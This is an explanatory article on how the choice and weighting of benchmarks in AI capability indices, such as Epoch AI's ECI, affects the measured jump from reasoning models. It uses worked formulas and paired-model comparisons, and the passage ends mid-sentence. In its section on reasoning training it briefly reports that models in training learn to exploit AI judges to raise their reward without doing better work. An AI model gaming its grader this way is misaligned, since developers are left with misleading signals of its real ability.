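# How the mix of subjects in AI capability indices affects the jump seen when reasoning models arrived

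## Capability indices and the arrival of reasoning models

A capability index combines an AI model's scores on several tests into a single number. Researchers use these indices to follow progress over years, because no single test stays useful that long. Several indices rose steeply in 2024 and 2025, when AI companies began to release reasoning models. These are language models trained through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-reward method, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a jump could mean that AI improved at everything, or only at the subjects the index includes.

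OpenAI released o1-mini, an early small reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It solved 70.0% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, a standard model without reasoning training, solved 9.3% in the results accompanying OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, o1-mini scored 85.2% and GPT-4o scored 88.7%. An index made of mathematics tests would therefore have shown a large gain that month, while one made of general-knowledge tests would have shown a small decline.

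### Benchmarks and saturation

AIME and MMLU are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which models are scored. A benchmark separates models only within a certain range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of models below this range and one of models above it. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old commonsense test, so WinoGrande doesn't help compare them.

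That second condition is saturation, when the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer registers gains. According to *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how saturated a benchmark is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its error. To reduce the effect of test size, they calculate the error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the result is about 0.84 on a test of 400 questions and about 0.41 on a test of 10,000, because the longer test has a smaller error.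 Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues' measure is also high when the top models cluster at a low score, which they call stagnation. They point out that a stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, and give reasoning models as one example. The same arrival can therefore widen the gaps between models on one part of an index while another part stays at its ceiling.

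### Two ways of combining scores

The simplest index is a weighted average of test scores. Its makers decide how much each subject counts, say a quarter of the total for mathematics. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models independently, is one example. Anyone can see what such an index contains, but it requires a score for every model on every test. Its makers also have to replace tests as they saturate, which makes scores from 2023 and 2026 hard to compare.

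Real data are full of gaps. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their solution was a version of the item response model, a statistical tool from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together, so that students who sat different exams can still be compared. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, rests on this approach. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now draws on 41 benchmarks. The central formula is

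$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope a sets how fast the predicted score climbs as C passes D.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A steeper benchmark separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability. Moving from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / a ECI points, where a is the slope, or about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

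Epoch AI fits the model by searching for the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce all the observed scores. An AI model that took both an old test and a new one links the two. The data don't determine the zero point or the unit, because the formula depends only on the difference between C and D, and shrinking a can cancel any stretching of the scale. Epoch AI sets both by fixing two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Reasoning models arrived between these two anchors, and because both scores were chosen, the 20-point gap is a convention. The pace in that period is informative only when compared with the pace in other years. Epoch AI likewise calls absolute slopes meaningless and relative changes in slope meaningful.

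No one sets a weight for mathematics in such an index, but the choice of benchmarks affects how much each subject counts in ways the formula doesn't show. Ho and colleagues say that their collection, while diverse, probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that if one benchmark were split into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice, even though the questions stayed the same. A subject's effective weight, the share of the index's movement due to that subject, can therefore differ from its share of the benchmarks.

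A more basic assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but adopt it for simplicity, and they find that the number still predicts most benchmark scores well. A single number works best when models improve in all subjects together, and the case of o1-mini is a reason to doubt that they did so in late 2024.

### How reasoning training works

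OpenAI described its method only in outline. The fullest early account came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave a base language model questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning. A program then marked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against prepared tests. Correct answers earned a reward, and answers that kept the reasoning inside the required tags earned a second reward of equal weight.

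Each answer's reward counts relative to the other 15. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Ignoring the reward for tags, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing, so the method needs questions that the model can solve only some of the time.

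Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason. As training went on, its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

This kind of training needs a grader that the model cannot fool. If a task has an answer that a machine can mark right or wrong, the machine can be that grader. For an essay, the developers would need a second AI model as judge, and Guo and colleagues found that a model in training learns to exploit such judges, raising its reward without doing better work. They did use judges of this kind on general requests for the final DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement stage. Software engineering tasks can be checked by running tests, but the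 tests are slow, so the team did little reinforcement learning there and saw no large gain over their previous model. OpenAI's *12 days*, a page of announcements from December 2024, describes a reinforcement method offered to customers and likewise recommends it mainly for tasks with a correct answer that is easy to grade.

Another reason to expect larger gains in mathematics is that writing out the reasoning helps more there than in most other subjects. Before reasoning models, users could prompt an ordinary model to think step by step. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of this method with direct answering, from 110 papers. Step-by-step answers added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the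 gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the answer. These were prompted models, and a model trained to reason at length may well benefit more outside mathematics. Still, the study shows a tilt towards mathematics that did not come from the choice of training rewards.

Longer thinking at answer time adds to the effect of training. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each problem. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, the model's answers abruptly lengthened and its accuracy jumped. Developers can also use extra computation to make repeated attempts. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% using the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 answers. One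 model therefore has several scores, and the people compiling an index have to choose which to enter.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the combined gain as computing power. To match the early reasoning models, GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. That estimate comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two mathematics benchmarks, so it covers only subjects where one would expect reasoning models to do especially well.

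### From o1-preview to GPT-5

OpenAI released its first public reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and published scores for the full o1 the same day. GPT-4o had scored 9.3% on AIME, and o1 scored 74.4%. On MMLU, GPT-4o had scored 88.0%, and o1 scored either 90.8% or 92.3%, because OpenAI's two announcements that day swap the figures for o1 and o1-preview. The MMLU gain was smaller partly because GPT-4o had only 12 points left to gain. Comparing the reduction in errors is fairer and shows a smaller difference between the two tests, with o1 making about 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o on AIME and between 23% and 36% fewer on MMLU. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks.

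OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, along with a system card describing the model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). Later that month, OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) introduced a setting that controls how long the model thinks. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 as a free download in January 2025 and published its training method. For o3, released on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) increased both the computation for reinforcement learning and the thinking time by a factor of about ten and still saw clear gains. It also trained o3 to use tools such as web search and to reason about images, which extended the method beyond text-only problems.

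OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made reasoning part of its default product. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request. With reasoning on, GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens, so the gains no longer came simply from longer reasoning.

### Level shift and slope change

A jump in an index can reflect either a level shift, which is a one-time rise that leaves the later rate of progress unchanged, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate itself. Suppose an index stands at 100 when reasoning models arrive and has been gaining 10 points a year. With a level shift, it might gain 5 points at once and then continue at 10 points a year. With a slope change, it might have no sudden gain but start rising by 15 points a year.

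| Time since arrival | No change | Level shift of 5 points | Slope change to 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 year | 110 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 years | 120 | 125 | 130 |
| 3 years | 130 | 135 | 145 |

A level shift and a slope change give the same number after one year, and only later data can distinguish them. The difference matters for forecasts because a level shift adds the same 5 points to any future year, while the effect of a slope change keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes the change in the ECI as a slope change, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

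The distinction is harder to apply than the table suggests because developers kept scaling up reasoning training after introducing it. OpenAI scaled it up tenfold between o1 and o3, and each increase could produce its own level shift. Several such shifts in quick succession look like a steeper line for as long as developers can keep adding them.

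## How the mix of subjects sets the size of a jump

How steep any of these rises looks depends on what the index contains. With hand-set weights the arithmetic is short. If subject d has weight w_d and its score changes by Δ_d, the index changes by

$$\Delta I = \sum_d w_d \, \Delta_d$$

Take o1-mini's scores against GPT-4o's, with AIME standing for mathematics and MMLU for knowledge. Mathematics rose by 60.7 points and knowledge fell by 3.5.

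| Weights (mathematics / knowledge) | From mathematics | From knowledge | Index gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | +42.49 | −1.05 | +41.44 |
| 30 / 70 | +18.21 | −2.45 | +15.76 |

The same release looks 2.6 times as large in the first index as in the second. With only two subjects, the sum can be rewritten as

$$\Delta I = \Delta_{\text{know}} + w_{\text{math}} \, (\Delta_{\text{math}} - \Delta_{\text{know}})$$

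Moving ten percentage points of weight from knowledge to mathematics therefore adds 6.4 points to the jump, a tenth of the difference between the two subjects' gains. If both subjects had gained equally, the weights would not affect the jump.

The table counts a point on AIME and a point on MMLU equally, although GPT-4o had far less room to improve on MMLU. An item response index is meant to correct for this by converting scores into estimates of capability, but the conversion introduces its own weights.

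### The implicit weights of an item response index

The simplest case to work out is a single AI model whose capability C is re-estimated while every benchmark's difficulty and slope stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a procedure of this kind for indices restricted to one subject. Least squares picks the C that makes the squared gaps between predicted scores p and observed scores s as small as possible in total. (Epoch AI's criterion also has a small penalty on large parameter values, which I leave out of the formulas below.)

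At the best C, a small change in C no longer reduces the total, which gives the condition

$$\sum_b g_b \, (p_b - s_b) = 0, \qquad g_b = a_b \, p_b (1 - p_b)$$

Here g is how much the predicted benchmark score rises per point of capability at the model's current level. On a benchmark with slope 0.1, g is 0.025 when the model scores 50% and 0.009 when it scores 90%.

Now suppose that the model has a separate ability in each subject. The abilities start out equal, so predictions and scores agree, and then ability in subject d rises by a small amount Δ_d. Observed scores in that subject rise by g·Δ_d, while the predicted scores rise by g·ΔC, where ΔC is the change in the index. Putting both into the condition and solving for ΔC gives

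$$\Delta C = \sum_d W_d \, \Delta_d, \qquad W_d = \frac{\sum_{b \in d} g_b^2}{\sum_{\text{all } b} g_b^2}$$

This has the same form as the hand-weighted sum, with W_d as the effective weight of the subject. The steepness g enters twice. When a test is near its ceiling, a gain in ability barely raises its score, and the test also has little influence on the fit, because changing C hardly alters its predicted score. Compared with a test of the same slope at 50%, a test at 90% has 13% of the weight, one at 95% has 4%, and one at 99% has about 0.2%. Tests that are far too hard lose weight in the same way, so a test at 10% has the same weight as one at 90%.

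Epoch AI says that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks with "the most signal" and that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. The formula supports the first claim, but harder benchmarks are more informative only for models strong enough to score somewhere in the middle on them.

The slope matters too, because it is also squared. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so it would count about 6.9 times as much as WeirdML in a least-squares refit for a model whose capability equals that difficulty. At a capability of 130, the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARC-AGI is nearly out of reach and WeirdML counts 3.3 times as much as ARC-AGI. At 174, the record set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), both tests are largely solved, but ARC-AGI is so close to its ceiling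 that WeirdML counts more than a hundred times as much. The same list of benchmarks can therefore produce quite different indices for models of different strength.

### A worked example

A hypothetical index has two mathematics benchmarks, on which a model scores 50%, and two knowledge benchmarks, on which it scores 90%. All four have a slope of 0.1.

| | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the list | 50% | 50% |
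| Score p | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| g = 0.1 × p(1 − p) | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| g² | 0.000625 | 0.000081 |
| Effective weight | 88.5% | 11.5% |

Suppose a new version of the model gains 10 points of ability in mathematics and 2 in knowledge. The plain average of the two gains is 6. The first-order formula gives 0.885 × 10 + 0.115 × 2, or about 9.1 index points, of which mathematics accounts for 97%.

The formula is exact only for small changes. The new version scores 73.1% on the mathematics tests and 91.7% on the knowledge tests, and refitting C to all four scores raises it by about 9.6 points, compared with the formula's estimate of 9.1. The rise is larger because the weights shift during the jump. As C rises, the predicted knowledge scores climb towards 96%, where the curve is even flatter, so mathematics has about 96% of the effective weight by the end.

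If the gains were swapped, so that a version gained 2 points in mathematics and 10 in knowledge, the average gain would still be 6, but the refitted index would rise by only about 2.5. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the first version was almost four times as large an advance.

This result depends partly on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which the score changes in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. It predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve. A straight line is as steep at 90% as at 50%, so the two subjects in the example would count equally if their tests had equal slopes. The index would then rise by 54% of the measured mathematics gain, compared with 96% under the logistic curve. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a nearly saturated test should lose influence.

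### How the mix drifts

Benchmarks saturate at different times, and an index's maintainers add new ones to keep it useful. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Choosing unsaturated tests is sensible, but it shifts the collection towards subjects that have hard tests. The next table shows how the effective weights of the four-test index change during such a shift, again with every slope at 0.1.

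| State of the index | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests at 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Knowledge tests reach 90% | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Maintainers add one mathematics and one coding test, both at 30% | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Maintainers drop the two knowledge tests | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Most of the shift happens before the maintainers change the list of tests. By the time they drop the knowledge tests, those tests account for only 7% of the index, so keeping them would have made the index look broad but added little actual breadth. In a hand-weighted average, knowledge would instead keep its nominal weight until the tests were removed, then lose it all at once unless the maintainers replaced them with harder knowledge tests.

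Drift of this kind can make progress appear to speed up when no subject has sped up. If mathematics ability grows by 10 points a year and knowledge ability by 2, the index gains 6 points a year at equal weights and about 9.1 once mathematics has 89% of the weight, which would look like a slope change of about 50%. If mathematics ability is already ahead of knowledge ability when the weight moves towards mathematics, the index also shows an upward level shift of roughly the change in weight times the gap between the two abilities.

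A test can gain influence abruptly, as real scores show. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The first test was nearly too easy for the model and the second was too hard, so neither could register much change in mathematical ability at that level. The table gives the weight of Mock AIME for later models, relative to its weight at a score of 50%. The weights are approximate because they are calculated from observed scores rather than predicted ones.

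| Model | Score on Mock AIME | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6% | 5% |
| o1, medium setting | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-5, high setting | 91% | 11% |

Mock AIME thus became influential just as reasoning models made their large gains on it, then lost most of that influence within a year. The first-order formula would badly understate a jump from 6% to 73% because it would use the small weight at the start, so only a full refit captures the effect. The later fall also shows that the drift doesn't always favour mathematics. Once models solve the competition problems, mathematics keeps its weight only if models begin to solve some harder problems, such as those in FrontierMath.

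The release dates of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used support the same conclusion. Of the sixteen released before 2023, twelve test language, common sense or general knowledge, two test mathematics, and none tests software engineering. The newer ones include two hard mathematics sets and at least four programming tests, although they also cover images, writing and games. A 2025 model scores close to the maximum on most of the old language tests, so their presence on the list is a poor guide to how much they affect its overall score.

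*General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, takes the objection further by calling benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests depend on the models they measure. It cites the 2024 acceleration as an example. The arithmetic above shows one way this could happen, but not how much of the observed acceleration came from it, which depends on how uneven the gains were.

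### Fitting the benchmarks at the same time

The derivation held difficulties and slopes fixed. The general ECI estimates them together with the capabilities, so a new model's scores can change what the index infers about the tests. If β stands for the full list of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and the matrix J records how much each predicted score changes with each of them, a small change Δs in the observed scores moves a least-squares fit by

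$$\Delta \beta = (J^{\top} J)^{-1} J^{\top} \Delta s$$

once the anchor models have fixed the scale. One model's capability now depends partly on other models' scores. Epoch AI notes that values can shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

This can conceal uneven progress. Suppose the data contained only two models, the old and new versions from the worked example. The fit could give the new version any capability gain X and still reproduce every score exactly, by setting the slope of the mathematics tests to 1/X and that of the knowledge tests to 0.2/X. The mathematics tests would appear steeper than the knowledge tests, and nothing in the fit would show that ability had grown five times as much in mathematics. The effective weight of mathematics would rise from 89% to 99.5%, because its tests would become five times as steep relative to the knowledge tests.

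Real data limit this freedom, because the same slopes have to fit many models at different levels. Even so, small prediction errors don't prove that the subjects advanced together. The gap between the two anchor models is fixed, so a change in the mix of subjects shows up only in where other models fall relative to the anchors.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting their index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. On their original scale, the full set gave a gain of 0.55 units a year. The reduced sets gave a median of 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, so the long-run trend is fairly stable, to within about a fifth. But random removal leaves the balance of subjects roughly unchanged, which makes it a milder test of the mix than removing all the mathematics and coding benchmarks would be. The test also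 covers only the average pace over the whole period, and a mix that barely affects that average could still change the size of the rise in late 2024.

### The Bayesian ECI

In November 2026 the ECI moved from least squares to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) justifies the change on the grounds that it gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow that range. The ECI now reports the mean of the remaining range for each AI model, together with a 90% interval. The new model keeps the same logistic curve but makes a different assumption about how far scores deviate from it.

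Least squares treats a miss of three percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 97%. The new model expects less scatter near the ends. Epoch AI gives the expected standard deviation as

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b. If σ_b is 0.05, scores typically stray by 5 percentage points at 50%, by 3 at 90% and by 1 at 99%. A small miss near the ceiling therefore carries more information than it did under least squares. To first order, a benchmark's weight is its squared steepness divided by the squared standard deviation:

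$$\frac{g_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2 \, p(1-p)} = \frac{a_b^2 \, p(1-p)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

The factor p(1 − p) now appears once instead of squared, so a test's weight falls more slowly as the test saturates. The table compares each weight with the same test's weight at 50%.

| Score | Least squares | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 13% | 36% |
| 95% | 4% | 19% |
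| 99% | 0.2% | 4% |

If all four tests in the worked example have equal noise, the effective weight of mathematics falls from 89% to 74% and the first-order gain falls from 9.1 points to 7.9, although the model's scores stay the same.

The noise level can have the opposite effect. The Bayesian model estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark, and the estimate is larger for a test whose scores follow general capability loosely. If the two knowledge tests were twice as noisy as the mathematics tests, their weight would fall to a quarter of what it was, and mathematics would have about 92% of the total. Subjects that develop differently from the rest can lose weight in this way. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted GeoBench, a test involving images, rather badly. Google's Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. A model with separate noise levels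 would tend to treat such a pattern as noise and give the test less weight, although the pattern may reflect a real difference in skill. In a collection where most tests reward mathematics and coding, subjects that don't move with them risk being discounted.

The Bayesian model also treats slopes differently. It estimates how much they typically vary across benchmarks and pulls poorly measured ones towards the common range. An uneven gain in a handful of scores is therefore less likely to produce an extreme slope, but slopes can still adapt where data are plentiful. The subject-specific indices take their difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit but estimate capability by least squares, so they keep the steeper discount for saturated tests.

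The new model describes scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. That is plausible because the distribution uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%. For a model with a predicted score of 95%, replacing 100% with 99.99% instead of 99.9% would increase that score's upward pull on the capability estimate by more than half, compared with about 2% under least squares. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every capability estimate rests partly on mid-range scores, but the model's perfect scores are still used.

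## The same model with and without reasoning training

The mix of subjects matters more when reasoning training raises scores more unevenly across subjects. The most direct evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same model, one with reasoning training and one without. These versions are mostly alike in size, data and other training methods, so the difference in their scores is closer to the effect of reasoning alone than the difference between two record-holding models released a year apart, which differ in all of these.

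### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its standard model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base model, V3-Base, and released them 25 days apart, in December 2024 and January 2025. The table below takes its scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. The last column allows for unequal room to improve by converting each pair of scores into a gain in ability, using the inverted item response formula:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{a}\left(\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\right)$$

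Here s₀ is V3's score and s₁ is R1's, and every test has the illustrative slope of 0.1 from the worked example.

| Subject | Test | V3 | R1 | Change in score | Ability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | +40.6 | +18.1 |
| Easier mathematics | MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | +7.1 | +13.6 |
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | +29.7 | +12.3 |
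| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| Code editing | Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | +3.7 | +1.5 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 | +5.5 |
| Exam knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 84.0% | +8.1 | +5.1 |
| Exam knowledge in Chinese | C-Eval | 86.5% | 91.8% | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 | +2.6 |
| Factual recall in Chinese | Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 | −1.9 |
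| Following instructions | IFEval | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 | −2.2 |

The average ability gain over the eleven tests is 5.7 points. AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench account for 70% of the total gain, and without them the average falls to 2.4. Assuming a different common slope would rescale the gains without changing their proportions, but real benchmarks have unequal slopes.

R1 gained far more on coding contest problems than on repairing or editing real software, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. The jump in an index therefore depends on which coding tests it includes, as well as how much weight it gives coding overall.

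Scores on knowledge tests also rose, mostly in science and mathematics. When DeepSeek's researchers broke down the MMLU results by subject, they were surprised to find that scores in the humanities and social sciences had improved too, and they suggested that long reasoning helps the model understand the question. Both models handle only text, so comparing them doesn't show how reasoning training affects work with images.

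R1's training also included stages that had little to do with reasoning, but DeepSeek published scores for intermediate versions, so some of the effects can be separated. The company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example conversations, then ran reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. It then fine-tuned the model again on both reasoning and general data, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning that added general requests. The table gives scores before and after each reinforcement learning stage.

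| Test | Reasoning stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1% → 83.8% | 83.1% → 84.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% → 28.2% | 24.9% → 30.1% |
| IFEval | 71.7% → 72.0% | 78.1% → 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1% → 55.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |

The final stage barely changed the AIME score but added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. In an index that included AlpacaEval, reasoning models would get credit for a large gain that came mostly from other training.

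The evidence that the reasoning stage improved factual recall is stronger. The base model scored 20.1% on SimpleQA, and R1-Zero, which added only reinforcement learning to that base, scored 30.3%, so practice on mathematics, code and logic seems to have helped the model recall facts. The same training lowered the IFEval score from 58.6% to 46.6%.

V3 is an imperfect baseline because, as Epoch AI notes, DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an early R1, a reasoning model built on an older base. That may be one reason V3 solved 39.2% of the AIME problems while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. If so, the table understates what reasoning training added, especially in mathematics.

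### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as a single model with two modes. The standard mode answers at once, and the extended thinking mode reasons at length first. Comparing the two modes avoids differences in fine-tuning, but it measures something narrower than comparing the DeepSeek pair does. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think at length, according to its system card, as quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Turning the thinking off doesn't undo that training, so the difference between the modes shows only what the longer reasoning adds.

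Most of the scores below come from tests by Artificial Analysis. Dataconomy's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Non-reasoning)* lists them for the standard mode, and Design for Online's *Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking)* lists them for the thinking mode. The instruction-following scores appeared in R&D World's coverage of the release, and the code-editing scores in Willison (2025).

| Subject | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
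|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME | 22.3% | 48.7% | +26.4 |
| Easier mathematics | MATH-500 | 85.0% | 94.7% | +9.7 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 65.6% | 77.2% | +11.6 |
| Hard expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 4.8% | 10.3% | +5.5 |
| Code editing | Aider | 60.4% | 64.9% | +4.5 |
| Exam knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 80.3% | 83.7% | +3.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 90.8% | 93.2% | +2.4 |

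Competition mathematics again gained the most, followed by science. Instruction following improved this time, which suggests that R1's small loss there came from its training and not from long reasoning itself. On the code-editing test, thinking raised the score by 4.5 points and roughly doubled the cost of the run, from $17.72 to $36.83. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic reports a notable boost from extended thinking in mathematics and science, even though it had optimised somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests than for business tasks.

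Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into separate indices, and the same model's gain from thinking varies widely with the mix of subjects in each. In scores from April 2026, turning on thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 21 to 56.3 on the Math Index, from 26.7 to 27.6 on the Coding Index and from 30.8 to 34.7 on the broader Intelligence Index.

The measured gain also depends on who tests the model and how. Anthropic reported an AIME score of 61.3% for the thinking mode, or 80.0% with extra computation spent on parallel attempts, while Artificial Analysis reported 48.7%. An index that took the standard score from one tester and the thinking score from another could easily double the apparent gain.

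### The gaps on the ECI

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in July 2025 as two models. The Instruct model answers directly, and the Thinking model reasons before answering. Epoch AI publishes ECI values with 90% intervals for this pair and the DeepSeek pair.

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
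| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |

The two models' intervals don't overlap in either pair. Each gap equals about a year of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate for the non-reasoning frontier, 6 points a year. DeepSeek's ECI gap of 6.6 summarizes in one number changes that ranged from a large gain in competition mathematics to small losses in instruction following and Chinese recall.

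The ECI data have only one entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 141.8. That is 7.5 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference includes four months of other improvements.

The label "without reasoning" became less reliable during 2025. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, which closed 60% of the original gap to R1, and Qwen3 Instruct came within a point of the January R1. One possible cause is that developers were training their ordinary models on the written reasoning of other models. DeepSeek showed that this can work well by fine-tuning several small models on 800,000 samples produced with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. On GPQA it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%, so its gains were mostly in mathematics.

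For its trend lines, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model. That includes Qwen3 Instruct. If Qwen3 Instruct was trained on reasoning data, the Qwen3 gap measures only the benefit of further reasoning, and the full effect would be larger than 5.7 points.

### Reasoning as extra training compute

Epoch AI's tenfold estimate of the gain from reasoning also rests on paired models. It starts from the regularity that models trained with more computation, or compute, score higher on benchmarks. The analysts collect the pre-training compute and the scores of one developer's models and fit an S-shaped curve f that turns compute into a predicted score. They then find the point at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide the compute at that point by the compute of its non-reasoning counterpart:

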